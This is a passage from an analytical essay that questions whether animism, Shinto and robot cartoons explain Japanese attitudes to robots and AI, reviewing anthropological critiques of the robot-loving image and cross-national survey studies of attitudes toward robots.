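Gygi mainly disputes the idea that modern techno-animism grew out of an ancient animism. Historians know very little about early Shinto. According to Gygi, its image as a peaceful religion of nature comes in large part from a loose group of writers from the 1970s to the 1990s who wanted to reconnect the Japanese with an original faith. One of them, Takeshi Umehara, traced this faith back to the Jōmon period, which ended more than two thousand years ago. Inken Prohl, a scholar of Japanese religion, examined the group's writings and judged it "highly improbable" that the ancient Japanese had a belief system that could accurately be called animistic.

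Gygi argues that anthropologists who derive today's robots from ancient Shinto are repeating the Japanese government's attempt to brand the country as a robot kingdom. He calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", meaning that it describes what outsiders think the Japanese think. Kureha similarly doubts that the Japanese have always lived in harmony with nature. He cites the historian Conrad Totman, who found that the Japanese had twice cut down forests on a disastrous scale before industrialisation. The second time, the authorities and villages saved what was left by restricting logging and planting trees, for practical reasons rather than from love of nature.

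Scholars still pair robots with ancient Shinto. The German Institute for Japanese Studies' *Report on the Workshop Discursive and Material Dimensions of the Digital Transformation* lists a September 2023 talk by Kojiro Honda called "Japanese Robot Culture and Ancient Shintoism", in a session whose subjects included "robots with heart" and "matter with soul". Anyone connecting the two has to show that the ancient belief existed and survived to the present, and Gygi's objections apply to both claims.

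But the friendly-robot explanation doesn't depend on the belief being ancient. If writers in the 1970s invented the tradition, it could still have influenced people who grew up in the 1980s. Gygi's history is a good reply to the claim that Japanese attitudes to machines are thousands of years old, but it doesn't show that these attitudes aren't animist now.

Gygi's own theory is more damaging to the animism explanation. He thinks that things seem alive because of how people handle them, and that Japan has a long history of techniques for making them seem alive. A Buddhist statue, for example, becomes a real presence of the Buddha only after a ceremony to open its eyes, and even then nobody expects it to move. When a statue supposedly stepped down from its altar in 1082 and joined a priest called Eikan as he walked around it, Eikan was so astonished that he stopped. He would have been less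 surprised if he had thought that statues were simply alive.

Objects seem especially alive when they resist us. The anthropologist Akinori Kubo spent time with Aibo owners and saw one of the dogs push its head through a paper screen. The owner attributed this to the dog's reckless personality, where an engineer would have blamed a faulty sensor. Other Aibos failed to recognise some voices because of their pitch, so they appeared to dislike certain people. The owners found their dogs enigmatic but didn't think they were alive. Gygi notes that Westerners do much the same when they suspect malice in a car that breaks down. If he is right, people sense a spirit in a machine partly because it doesn't do what they want. Such behaviour is charming in a small robot dog, but would be much less so in a machine that could do serious damage.

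In two of Gygi's other examples, people warmed to robots because the robots had no inner self, which is nearly the opposite of animism. At a public event, an android called ASUNA kept looking steadily at a disabled visitor, who was moved to tears of joy. The visitor explained that people either looked away or seemed to stare, whereas the android had no hidden judgements. A Japanese friend who went with Gygi to a dance performance in London found the small robots on stage cuter than children or animals because they had no ego.

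### Spirits with grudges

In Japanese legend, a tool used for a very long time can acquire a soul and become a god or a monster, called a *tsukumogami*. The best-known account is *Tsukumogami-ki*, an illustrated tale that probably dates from the Muromachi period (1336–1573). Households throw out their old tools during the year-end cleaning. Furious at being discarded after years of service, the tools become monsters and kill and eat people. Buddhist powers subdue them, and they repent and reach enlightenment. The ending fits Mori's views, and the tools' grievance resembles that of the robots in "The Blue Knight". But the tale's audience also learned that objects with minds can turn on their owners.

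Kureha uses these legends to distinguish thinking that a thing has a soul from being friendly to it, two attitudes that writers on techno-animism tend to conflate. Someone who hits a television for losing its picture is treating it like a living creature, but not kindly. In a study of children who abused a robot, many saw it as more like a person than a machine and mistreated it anyway, out of curiosity, for fun or because others told them to.

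Powerful spirits were also frightening. Kureha cites the religion scholar Nakamura, who found that memorial rites for whales came from fear and awe of the animals and had little to do with kindness. Gygi cites a study of Japan's earliest local records that suggests people had a violent relationship with their gods before pacifying them.

This history is a problem for the most ambitious argument in Kureha's survey. In 2018 the roboticist Nakajima wrote that the Japanese aren't troubled by superior beings all around them, because they are used to gods in mountains, rivers and trees. He thought people with a single all-powerful God find it harder to accept that humans could create something greater than themselves. Even if Nakajima is right that superior beings seem less strange in Japan, they could still seem dangerous, just as a farmer who thanks a river god for water may also dread its floods.

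### What surveys of animist belief have found

Some surveys support the claim that Japanese people are more willing to attribute souls to things. Kureha reports that in a 1999 survey, Japanese respondents were more likely than British and Irish students to agree that both living and non-living things have life or a spirit. In a 2020 survey, Japanese students were significantly more likely than American students to say that a soul can dwell in an object.

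Japan looks less unusual in larger surveys. Pew Research Center (2024) found that half of Japanese adults thought mountains, rivers or trees had their own spirits. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025), which used slightly different wording, reports that 70 per cent of Colombians and 73 per cent of Filipinos said parts of nature can have spirits or spiritual energies. Fewer people believed this of objects such as crystals, jewels or stones. Only 22 per cent of Japanese Buddhists did, and the same share of Japanese people with no religion. East Asians and Europeans were generally the least likely to hold this belief. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly everyone in Japan sees spirits in manufactured things, although beliefs about crystals may not match attitudes to robots, and someone who has no view on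 crystals may still hesitate to throw away a doll.

The most useful study measures animism and attitudes to robots in the same people. *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States. Its measure of animism combined questions about attachment to objects, the souls of handmade things, and whether, for example, the ocean has consciousness. Respondents also rated the acceptability of 13 ways of mistreating a robot, such as shooting at it with a pellet gun. The table gives the results in standard deviations. The last row shows how much more a person cared about robots for each additional standard deviation of animism.

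| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average animism | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average moral care for robots | −0.27 | 0.25 |
| Link between animism and care | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Japanese respondents cared considerably more about robots than Americans did, but they were no more animistic. Multiplying the 0.02 difference in animism by 0.19, the strength of the link between animism and moral care for robots in Japan, gives about 0.004. That is less than 1 per cent of the 0.52 gap in moral care. The two groups differed more in anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the centre and purpose of the world. Americans scored 0.34 higher, and more anthropocentric Americans cared less about robots. If religion contributes to the gap, American ideas about human superiority may matter more than Japanese ideas about spirits.

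The last row offers some support for the animist explanation. In Japan, more animistic people cared more about robots, whereas in the United States they cared slightly less. Perhaps Japanese people readily extend their animism to robots, while Americans limit theirs to things like dolls and oceans. An earlier Japanese study, which Ikari and colleagues cite, also found that more animistic people were more inclined to believe in friendship with robots.

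The comparison of averages could also understate animism in Japan. Ikari and colleagues left out questions about divinity in nature because these were too closely tied to Shinto, but those questions might have shown a national difference. The Japanese sample also scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on empathic concern and almost a full standard deviation lower on taking other people's perspectives. If part of that gap reflects a reluctance to agree with survey statements, the equal animism scores may hide a real difference.

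A more basic limitation is that the study measured care for robots rather than trust in them. A person can believe it is wrong to torment a tiger and still refuse to get into its cage. Animism would support the friendly-robot explanation only if it made people expect machines to behave well, and Ikari and colleagues didn't ask about that.

What people attribute to the machine also matters. *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*, by Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues, distinguishes between treating a robot as biologically alive and crediting it with thoughts and perceptions while knowing that someone made it. The study found the first kind in three-year-olds. An adult who credits an AI with thoughts is not mistaking it for a living thing, and a hostile AI would be dangerous because of its thoughts.

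### Animism as a habit

Defenders can reasonably reply to these surveys that a questionnaire about souls could miss animism in Japan, because people practise it but seldom put it into words. Kitano wrote that the Japanese practise it in everyday life "in an unvocal manner". Three-quarters of the Japanese sample in Ikari and colleagues' study said they weren't religious, but many people who would say so still visit shrines. Martial artists greet their swords before training. Hasumi, who developed the robot Pepper, said he knew it wasn't alive but caught himself being gentle with it.

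The reply makes the explanation harder to test, but some evidence already bears on it. The animism questions that Ikari and colleagues used were designed to capture how people treat objects as well as what they believe about them, and the two countries scored the same on these questions. How often people visited temples, shrines or churches also made no significant difference to their care for robots in either country. The attendance result isn't decisive, because people also visit shrines to sightsee or to pray for their families, which doesn't involve treating an object as alive.

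Researchers could run a better test by asking people in Japan and the United States what they have done with particular objects, such as whether they have taken a doll to a temple, named a car, thanked an old phone before recycling it, or kept a broken robot because throwing it out felt wrong. They could then see whether, among people who give the same answers about souls, those with more of these habits trust machines more. To measure trust, they could give participants an AI assistant that sometimes makes mistakes and record how often they check its work. They should ask separately whether a highly capable AI might turn against people. If the link between these habits and trust were as strong as the Japanese one between animism and moral care, about 215 people per country would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For a correlation of 0.1, they would need about 780 per country.

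An experiment could show whether the habit causes the trust. Researchers could ask half of the participants to say goodbye to an old device in a short ceremony and the other half to put it in a recycling box, before everyone works with the AI assistant. But one ceremony can't reproduce the effect of growing up with many, so a null result would be only weak evidence that the habit doesn't matter. The survey would be more informative. If people who hold funerals for robot dogs check an AI's work as often as their neighbours do, and are just as afraid of what it might become, then their animism makes them kinder to machines but not more trusting of them.

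## How Japan came to be described as a robot-loving nation

Over about fifty years, manufacturers, ministries, engineers and journalists built up the idea that the Japanese love robots, and many of them had a product to sell or a budget to defend. Critics rely largely on this history when they reject the friendly-robot explanation as cultural essentialism, which means explaining people's behaviour by a fixed, uniform national character. They have a strong case that interested parties promoted the image, but it is less clear what that implies about its accuracy.

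### From factory robots to household robots

Kawasaki Heavy Industries built Japan's first industrial robots in 1969, under licence from the Connecticut company Unimation. By the early 1980s Japan led the world in factory robots, and foreign visitors wanted to know why. They came home with stories about robots that were given names and Shinto blessings, much like the story Joi Ito heard at the Honda Foundation. These stories were more interesting and easier to photograph than explanations based on labour shortages and job security.

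Šabanović (2014) points out in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* that the "Robot Kingdom" label of the 1980s covered both Japan's lead in industrial robots and a seemingly unique readiness to accept robots as companions. Anyone could check the lead by counting robots. The readiness seemed to follow from the lead, but companies buy industrial robots for the work they do, which doesn't show that people are ready to accept robots as companions.

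Public affection for robots became commercially important in the 1990s. Japan's economic bubble had burst, its population was ageing, and the economy ministry turned towards social robots, which are meant for everyday life with people. Companies that sell robots for the home need the public to like them, while makers of factory robots only have to satisfy factory managers. Celia Spoden, who described the ministry's shift at a 2023 workshop of the German Institute for Japanese Studies, said the ministry hoped to create new markets as well as improve people's lives.

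Some makers linked their robots to Japanese history. Mitsubishi named its household robot Wakamaru after a famous twelfth-century general and made it look like a samurai in formal dress. In *The making of national robot history in Japan* (2018), Kovacic examined how companies and government bodies construct such "lineages". She connects them with *monozukuri*, a word for manufacturing that also suggests craftsmanship, and with the museums, rituals and popular characters that make robots seem at home in Japan. These lineages make robots easier to present as Japanese than a history that starts with a machine licensed from Connecticut.

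The largest showpiece was the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, which had over 22 million visitors. About a hundred kinds of robot cleaned, gave directions, provided security and looked after children. At the entrance to the robot pavilion, the organisers displayed *karakuri*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867), as forerunners of the robots inside. The Japanese robotics association and a government technology agency also wrote safety guidelines for the event, to prevent any mishap that might "hinder a healthy penetration of robots into human lives". They evidently thought an accident could damage the public's goodwill towards robots, whatever the influence of Shinto or Astro Boy.

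People began to describe the dolls as ancestors of Japanese robots quite late. Šabanović, citing the historian Kenji Ito (a different person from Joi Ito), reports that the dolls were relatively obscure until the 1960s, when they resurfaced in response to the charge that Japan's technology came from elsewhere. Kenji Ito also found that popular pictures of robots in the 1930s showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. Šabanović therefore treats the link between dolls and robots as an "invented tradition", the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for something recent that people present as old.

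In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura exhibited an unthreatening robot, Gakutensoku, which was more than three metres tall and could smile. The anthropologist Daniel White sees it as the start of a Japanese tradition of showing robots to the public.

Foreign writers repeated the friendly version of this history. According to an article in Reactor, an online science fiction and fantasy magazine, the reason so much Japanese fiction has helpful robots "lies centuries in the past", in the Edo period. The article relies mainly on Timothy Hornyak's *Loving the Machine* (2006), a history of Japanese robots. The lineage that the Expo's organisers showed visitors thus reached English-speaking readers as an explanation of the Japanese taste for helpful robots.

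Publicity films exaggerated what robots could do. In *Looking Ahead by Going Back* (2018), an essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson warns that makers typically speed up footage of moving robots, sometimes by a factor of ten to thirty. Most robots were still prototypes, and people met them in laboratories, showrooms, museums and closely monitored trials. Robertson found it hard to dispel the impression that commuters in Tokyo share the pavement with humanoid robots.

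### A family from the year 2025

In 2007 Shinzō Abe's government published Innovation 25, a plan for Japanese life in 2025. It included an illustrated story about the Inobes, whose name is short for *inobēshon*, "innovation". The family consists of a married couple, their children and one set of grandparents. A humanoid housekeeper and other robots do the housework and look after the young and the old.

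Robertson reads the Inobes as a nostalgic picture of the traditional household with robots added. She argues that officials hoped, without saying so, that women would be more willing to marry, have children and live with elderly relatives if machines did the work that put them off. She calls this "retro-tech", meaning new technology that people use to preserve an old social order. Her evidence is the plan, which shows what officials wanted but not what Japanese women thought of it.

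Robertson doesn't think this is unique to Japan. American advertisements for the home robots Jibo and Mother showed them with conventional, well-off white families. In an interview with Daniel White, she said that robots are expensive, so their developers depend on states and corporations, and the robots reflect their sponsors' values. She also said that researchers' religious backgrounds, whether Shinto, Buddhist or Christian, don't seem to affect how they work together in the laboratory.

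But Robertson's own account also explains attitudes to robots by something distinctively Japanese, using the family system in place of Shinto. In 2010 the therapy robot Paro, which looks like a baby seal, received a household register, a document otherwise limited to Japanese nationals, with its inventor listed as its father. Robertson admits this was gimmicky, yet takes it as a sign that in Japan a robot's place depends on how it bonds with a household. The family system may well be a better explanation than Shinto, since it has laws and paperwork that a historian can examine.

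In January 2015, on receiving a new robot strategy, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said that Japan had "led the world as a major player in robotics development" but faced growing competition (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Robot Revolution Realization Council*, 2015). The strategy opens with a section on "Japan as a robotics superpower" (Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, *New Robot Strategy*, 2015). In its outline of the strategy, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2015) based that description on the number of industrial robots that Japan shipped and had in operation, and admitted that China was already installing more. These figures measure manufacturing, so they are not evidence that the Japanese public is fond of robots.

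According to a Japanese-language summary from the Cabinet Secretariat, the government wanted Japan to become a country that used robots more than any other, with robots part of daily life nationwide. It planned to change the rules and institutions that stood in the way, creating a "robot barrier-free society," and hoped for robot projects worth 100 billion yen by 2020.

Japan also has a history of using characters such as Astro Boy and Doraemon to promote technology, the anthropologist James Wright told the 2023 workshop. He cited a 2016 project in Kanagawa Prefecture that came with an animated film about a town full of robots in 2028. The target date for living with robots keeps changing. The Inobes' robots were due in 2025, and the government's current research programme, Moonshot, aims for robots that learn and act alongside people by 2050. The economy ministry has started work on a strategy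 for AI-powered robots by reviewing why Japan is weak in service robots, according to MLex's *Japan begins drafting national AI robotics strategy, eyes service robot gap*.

### How engineers use the story

Šabanović studied the people who build the robots. She spent four months at a government research institute in 2005, interviewed 25 researchers at sixteen other laboratories, and kept in touch with the field afterwards. The researchers brought up culture without being asked, although they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, and she thinks that the presence of an English-speaking visitor implicitly prompted them. The same themes appeared in their publications, so they weren't raising them only for her benefit.

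Paro's designer, Takanori Shibata, took her to his factory in Nanto, a town known for silk, paper and woodcarving, and compared the robot with the local crafts. Paro comes with a birth certificate naming Nanto as its birthplace. Workers there do trim each robot's fur by hand. But Paro's parts come from companies around the world, and Shibata developed it partly while visiting MIT and the University of Zurich, neither of which appears in this account of its origins. (Šabanović has since worked with Shibata on research, so she is hardly a hostile witness.)

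The engineers behind HRP-2, a humanoid robot, considered modelling it on Astro Boy. One of them had blueprints of the character on his office wall. They decided against it mainly because the slim, rounded body left too little room for parts, but they also worried that people would object to a childlike robot doing work. Instead they hired a designer from *Patlabor*, an animated series in which robots do construction and police work.

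HRP-2 took two years to build, and the team then spent six years looking for a commercial use without finding one. The robot later learned a folk dance, which the project presented as a way to preserve traditions that people might not carry on. A group of country hotels offered to buy it as an attraction. The engineers valued the dance mostly as a step towards harder tasks, and one of them admitted that the fast movements were wrecking the robot.

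The strongest claims about culture came from researchers at Waseda University who were trying to give robots *kokoro*, a word that covers heart, mind and spirit. When one professor presented the idea at an AI conference, a European told him it was wrong. The professor attributed the disagreement to animism, which he thought made it easy for people in Japan, Korea and China to imagine minds in stones, trees and machines. Šabanović observes that these accounts leave out American work on robots such as Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, which also used emotions to guide its behaviour. Presenting an approach as Japanese helps a laboratory stand out internationally, even if the approach isn't unique.

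White and another anthropologist, Hirofumi Katsuno, have studied the same emphasis on heart among engineers of emotional AI. According to Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, they treat it as a political practice, a way of setting Japan's robotics apart from other countries'. But they also take the engineers seriously as thinkers, including their claim to feel that robots feel. Many of these robots also rely on American psychology, which complicates the national story. In a talk at the German Institute for Japanese Studies workshop, White said that many of them, including the popular companion Lovot, read faces using Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions.

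Some prominent engineers reject the religious part of this account. In 2017 interviews, Masahiro Mori, who wrote that robots have Buddha-nature, and Hiroshi Ishiguro, known for his lifelike androids, both dismissed the supposed connection between robots and Shinto.

### Robots in care homes

In *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright (2023) tests the image of Japan as a robot-loving nation against fieldwork in places where people developed care robots and places where they tried to use them. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) summarises what happened in the care homes. The robots needed looking after, which gave the staff more work and got in the way of the most meaningful parts of the job, and the homes eventually sent them back. Only about a tenth of Japan's eldercare institutions had introduced care robots, and fewer than half of the staff there found them useful.

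*Staging the Robot*, based on fourteen months in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022 and 2023, helps to explain the gap between Japan's robot-loving image and what happens in its care homes. It finds that government, industry, the media and academics present care robots as already safe, reliable and efficient, often without considering the people who would have to use them. The Association for Anthropology, Gerontology and the Life Course's *Relatives and Robots* acknowledges that evidence about real use is still patchy.

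Wright's evidence weakens the claim that Japanese culture makes robots easy to introduce. It does less to weaken the claim that Japanese people feel warmly about them, because a care worker can love Doraemon and still send back a lifting machine that takes ten minutes to set up. The evidence also concerns machines that performed poorly, whereas warnings about AI catastrophe concern a superintelligence that is dangerous because it performs so well.

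### Nihonjinron and techno-orientalism

*Nihonjinron*, "theories about the Japanese", is a genre of writing that explains Japan by its supposed cultural uniqueness. At a 2007 robot ethics workshop in Rome, for example, the Waseda roboticist Atsuo Takanishi said that the Japanese treat everything as if it had a soul. He linked this to a claim from Tadanobu Tsunoda's *The Japanese Brain* that Japanese people process the sounds of nature on the left side of the brain, which handles language, while Westerners use the right. Tsunoda's research is controversial, but Takanishi could use it to present a market for robots as a product of Japanese neurology.

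Techno-orientalism is the Western habit of picturing East Asia as futuristic, machine-like and alien. In a 1995 chapter on America's and Europe's "Japan panic", the British scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins argued that Japan's success had unsettled Westerners, who were used to thinking of modernity as their own and responded by imagining the Japanese as cold and robotic. Kerry McInerney, who studies the politics of AI, adds that the stereotype combines an ancient past with a dystopian future and makes the East seem advanced but morally empty.

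The consequences went beyond novels and films. In the 1980s, Republican lawmakers smashed Japanese products on Capitol Hill. In the same decade, two white workers who blamed Japan for the loss of American jobs killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American. McInerney thinks that when Americans talk of an AI arms race, they now portray China much as they once portrayed Japan.

Both the flattering tradition and the insulting one assume that the Japanese relate to machines unlike anyone else, so each can easily be used as evidence for the other. For example, a Japanese company advertises a special bond with robots, a foreign journalist reports it as an exotic fact, and a Japanese writer can then cite the foreigner's fascination as proof of the bond. Spoden calls the Japanese half of this exchange self-orientalisation. Berthin notes in *Touch Future x ROBOT* that the belief in Japan's unique affinity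 for robots is common both inside and outside the country, but the two groups of believers have drawn on each other's accounts.

In a talk on ancient Shinto, the Japanese scholar Kojiro Honda argued that the Japanese subconsciously accept that objects have souls and so generally don't fear robots. Part of his evidence was the impression of a Victorian-era visitor, the American astronomer Percival Lowell, who wrote in 1895 that the Japanese are Shinto "by virtue of being". Honda didn't think that Shinto makes the Japanese welcome every advanced technology. He said that they view transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human abilities, very differently from robots.

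### What the critics have proved

The critics have shown that companies and governments promoted the image of Japan as a robot-loving nation, that some of its supposedly ancient roots are modern, and that engineers use it to win acceptance for their work. None of this makes the image false. People can profit from promoting a true claim, as toothpaste companies do when they say that fluoride prevents tooth decay.

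Zhang (2023), in *How Does Culture Travel?*, draws on the anthropologists' work to argue more broadly that culture is best seen as a set of interpretations rather than an objective fact. That approach is reasonable for studying how roboticists use the word "culture", but it can't show how many people in Japan are nervous about AI, or whether those who watched more *Doraemon* are less nervous. The friendly-robot explanation depends on the answers to questions like these.

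What the critique weakens is testimony. If a Japanese engineer says that Astro Boy made the public trust robots, the remark is informative only if the engineer would have been less likely to make it had it been untrue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of engineers would say this if it were true, and 70 per cent would say it anyway because they have heard it all their lives. Someone who started with even odds should then think the claim has a probability of:

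0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 53 per cent

Agreement between people who learned an explanation from the same books and exhibitions is weak evidence for it. This applies to what Shibata and Hiroki Habuka said about the effect of robot cartoons on the public, though both may be right. Masato Hirose's recollection that his superiors at Honda asked for something like Astro Boy is stronger evidence, because he was reporting an instruction he received rather than a theory about the Japanese public.

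Survey evidence is less vulnerable because respondents were describing their own feelings, not explaining Japan. This applies both to the people who told Ipsos that AI products didn't make them nervous and to the Japanese respondents in Ikari and colleagues' study who objected more than Americans did to mistreating a robot. Some respondents may have answered as they thought members of a robot-loving nation should, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

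### When a promoted image comes true

A Waseda researcher told Gray that generations of Japanese schoolchildren have grown up visiting robot exhibits and reading robot stories, and that this has created familiarity and trust. If so, the companies and officials who promoted Japan's image as a robot-loving nation helped to produce the attitude they described. Astro Boy would still be part of the explanation, but partly as an advertisement, and the attitude could fade within a generation if the advertising stopped.

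Age differences in Pew's survey offer slight support for this. The gap between Japanese and American concern was larger among people under 35 than among older people. The younger Japanese grew up after companies and the government had begun promoting robots for the home, and many were of school age during the Aichi Expo. But they also grew up with smartphones and many other changes that could explain the pattern.

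Government promotion doesn't always persuade the Japanese public, either. Wright points to the My Number identity card, which officials promoted as part of the same high-tech future. After the system exposed thousands of people's personal information, the public returned almost half a million cards.

In a 2026 Stanford master's thesis, Gray thinks that critics such as Šabanović and Robertson have been too quick to deconstruct cultural claims. When roboticists talk about Shinto or friendly cartoon robots, Gray treats this as a commitment that guides what they build, not as proof of a national worldview, so the claims need not be true of Japan as a whole. An engineer who believes robots should be gentle companions will design gentler robots, and people who meet those robots will have more reason to like them.

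The main example is Robot Friendly, a volunteer project that gives blue stickers to shops and cafés that welcome customers who bring robots. Once a café has put up the sticker, these customers receive a friendlier welcome there. The project's founder, Tomomi Ota, has lived with a Pepper robot since 2014, and more than sixty "ambassadors" now recruit new venues. At the 2025 Expo in Osaka, the project presented three principles for people and robots: mutual respect, membership in society and growing together.

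But the project exists because robot owners were afraid of being turned away. One ambassador, an older man in Tokyo, remembers disapproval in shops and says that four years earlier he rarely saw anyone else out with a robot. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in Japan has loved robots since the 1950s. Gray also spoke mostly to enthusiasts and people in the industry, and the thesis's contrast between Japanese "symbiosis" and Western "replacement" relies heavily on Gray's time at one Western robotics company.

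The ambassador lives with a Lovot called Sakura, a small, needy robot that can't speak. He says he couldn't imagine life without her, and he mentioned Doraemon when explaining why robots fit into Japanese families. Yet he told Gray that humanoid robots frighten him because "we might be conquered by them in the future". He finds Sakura reassuring because she depends on him.

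## Whether Japanese people like robots more, and whether fiction is the reason

Studies don't consistently find that Japanese people like robots more than people elsewhere do. Some find that they feel a little warmer towards robots, others that they are more afraid of them, and the result often depends on the question and the robot. Even fewer studies have looked at whether fiction affects these feelings, and hardly any of those cover the comics and cartoons that the friendly-robot explanation relies on.

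### How to measure liking for a robot

Many researchers use the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, a questionnaire that Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with 14 statements about interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and emotions in dealings with robots. A typical statement expresses concern that robots would be a bad influence on children. Researchers reverse the scores for favourable statements, such as one about feeling comforted by robots that have emotions, so a higher total always means a more negative attitude.

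People may not know what they feel about robots, or may prefer not to say. The implicit association test tries to get around both problems by timing them. Participants use two keys to sort pictures of robots and humans, and then pleasant and unpleasant words. Next they do both tasks at once, with robots and unpleasant words on one key and humans and pleasant words on the other. Finally the pairing changes, so that robots share a key with pleasant words. People who associate robots with unpleasant things should be slower after the change. The score is:

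D = (average time when robots share a key with pleasant words − average time when they share one with unpleasant words) / standard deviation of the times

Suppose someone averages 800 milliseconds with the first pairing in the formula and 720 with the second, with a standard deviation of 200. D is then (800 − 720) / 200, or 0.4. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) treat a score of about 0.15 as a slight preference for humans, 0.35 as a moderate one and 0.65 as a strong one.

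The test measures associations, which can differ from beliefs. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) gives the example of heavy drinkers, who associated alcohol with bad things in the standard test but with good things in a version designed to detect personal preferences. They had perhaps absorbed society's disapproval of drinking without sharing it. People could absorb their country's image of robots in the same way.

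### Comparisons with Americans

MacDorman and colleagues gave both kinds of test to randomly invited staff at Osaka University and Indiana University, including 237 people in Japan and 479 in the United States. Only about 5 per cent of the Japanese participants were women, compared with nearly half of the Americans, so the fairest comparison is between the men.

Both groups preferred people to robots. On a scale from −3 (a strong preference for people) to +3 (a strong preference for robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23. This gap is about 0.4 standard deviations. If we picked one man from each country at random, the Japanese man would score higher about 61 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The Japanese men also reported more warmth towards robots, averaging 0.94 on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with 0.42 for the American men.

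On the implicit test, the gap in pleasantness disappeared. Men in both countries associated pleasant words more strongly with humans than with robots, by the same margin of 0.40. In another version of the test, which used silhouettes of weapons, both groups linked weapons more readily to robots than to humans, and American men did so more strongly (0.23) than Japanese men (0.15). MacDorman and colleagues suggest that Americans may be more likely to think of military robots because more American robotics money has gone into defence. If so, robots do mean different things to people in the two countries, but because of defence funding rather than comics.

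Barthelmess and Furbach, who presented Astro Boy and Shinto as signs of a distinctive Japanese attitude to robots, said this study had failed to prove any difference and suggested that its choice of highly educated participants might be the reason. Professors may well be unusual, but these were the right age to test whether Astro Boy had an influence. The average participant was about 44, and so was born around 1964, the year after the cartoon first appeared on Japanese television. If childhood cartoons have a strong and lasting effect, a university education shouldn't have removed most of it.

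For *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) gave the attitude scale to 467 people from seven countries. They recruited about half through universities and the rest through online groups for Aibo enthusiasts. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more negative attitudes.

| Country | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Emotions in dealings with robots |
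|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Later researchers often cite this study as evidence that the Japanese worry about robots. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that Japanese participants were concerned about robots' impact on society and particularly about emotions. The scores only narrowly support the conclusion about emotions. They don't support the one about society, because Japan's score of 2.63 is below the midpoint of the scale and less negative than those of four of the other six countries.

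Americans had less negative scores than the Japanese in all three columns, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For interacting with robots, the reported p-value was 0.20, meaning that chance could easily produce such a gap. But Bartneck and colleagues had compared every pair of countries, 21 in all, and corrected for this with a method that multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Without the correction, the p-value is 0.20 / 21, or about 0.01. A researcher who had set out to compare only Japan and the United States would have reported that Americans were less negative about interacting with robots.

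That gap is also about 0.4 of a standard deviation, the same size as the gap in preference between the university staff but in the opposite direction. The share of Aibo enthusiasts can't easily explain it, because it was about 60 per cent in both the Japanese and the American samples. But the American sample had only 59 people, and American robot enthusiasts may be keener than Japanese ones.

Newer research tends to find Japanese people warmer towards machines, at least those that act or look like people. Castelo and Sarvary's *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (2022) found Japanese participants more comfortable than Americans with robots that resemble humans. Folk, Wu and Heine's *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (2025) found that people in Japan and China viewed companionship chatbots more favourably than Americans did. They were also more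 inclined to attribute human qualities to technology, which helped to account for the difference. Since China showed the same pattern, explaining Japanese attitudes may not require a cause specific to Japan.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus et al., 2025) examined behaviour rather than opinions. Participants played games in which they could cooperate with a partner or take advantage of the partner's cooperation. Americans took advantage of artificial agents more than of other people. In Japan, participants treated the two alike, and those who exploited a machine felt about as bad as those who exploited a person.

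This is some of the best evidence that machines have a different standing in Japan, because the participants' choices had consequences within the game. But equal treatment doesn't by itself show warmth toward machines, since players can also treat humans and machines alike by being less generous to people. The participants also had power over the machines in these games, and people who feel guilty about cheating a harmless program may still fear one that could cheat them.

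### Comparisons with Europeans and Australians

The clearest evidence of Japanese warmth towards robots comes from a comparison with Britain. *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, reports an online survey of 100 people in each country in early 2014. Half were in their twenties and half in their fifties, with equal numbers of men and women. The researchers combined answers to 30 questions about humanoid robots into measures of negative feelings, hopes and a deeper unease.

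The British had more negative feelings. Nationality accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in these scores, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.7 of a standard deviation. But overall, British and Japanese people had similar hopes for humanoid robots, and British people in their twenties had higher hopes than Japanese people of the same age.

Some of the gap in negative feelings may come from the questions. All nine statements in that measure count agreement as negative, including one that the makers of humanoid robots should compensate people harmed in accidents. A British respondent who strongly believes manufacturers should be liable for their products would therefore score as more negative about robots. Japanese respondents also tend to agree with fewer survey statements of any kind, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't agree less with the hopeful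 statements.

Young Japanese people's answers raise another doubt. Those with more negative feelings also tended to have higher hopes (a correlation of 0.38). Among British people in their fifties, more negative feelings went with lower hopes (−0.40), as one would expect. Some of the young Japanese may have had mixed feelings, but others may have been readier to agree with whatever they read.

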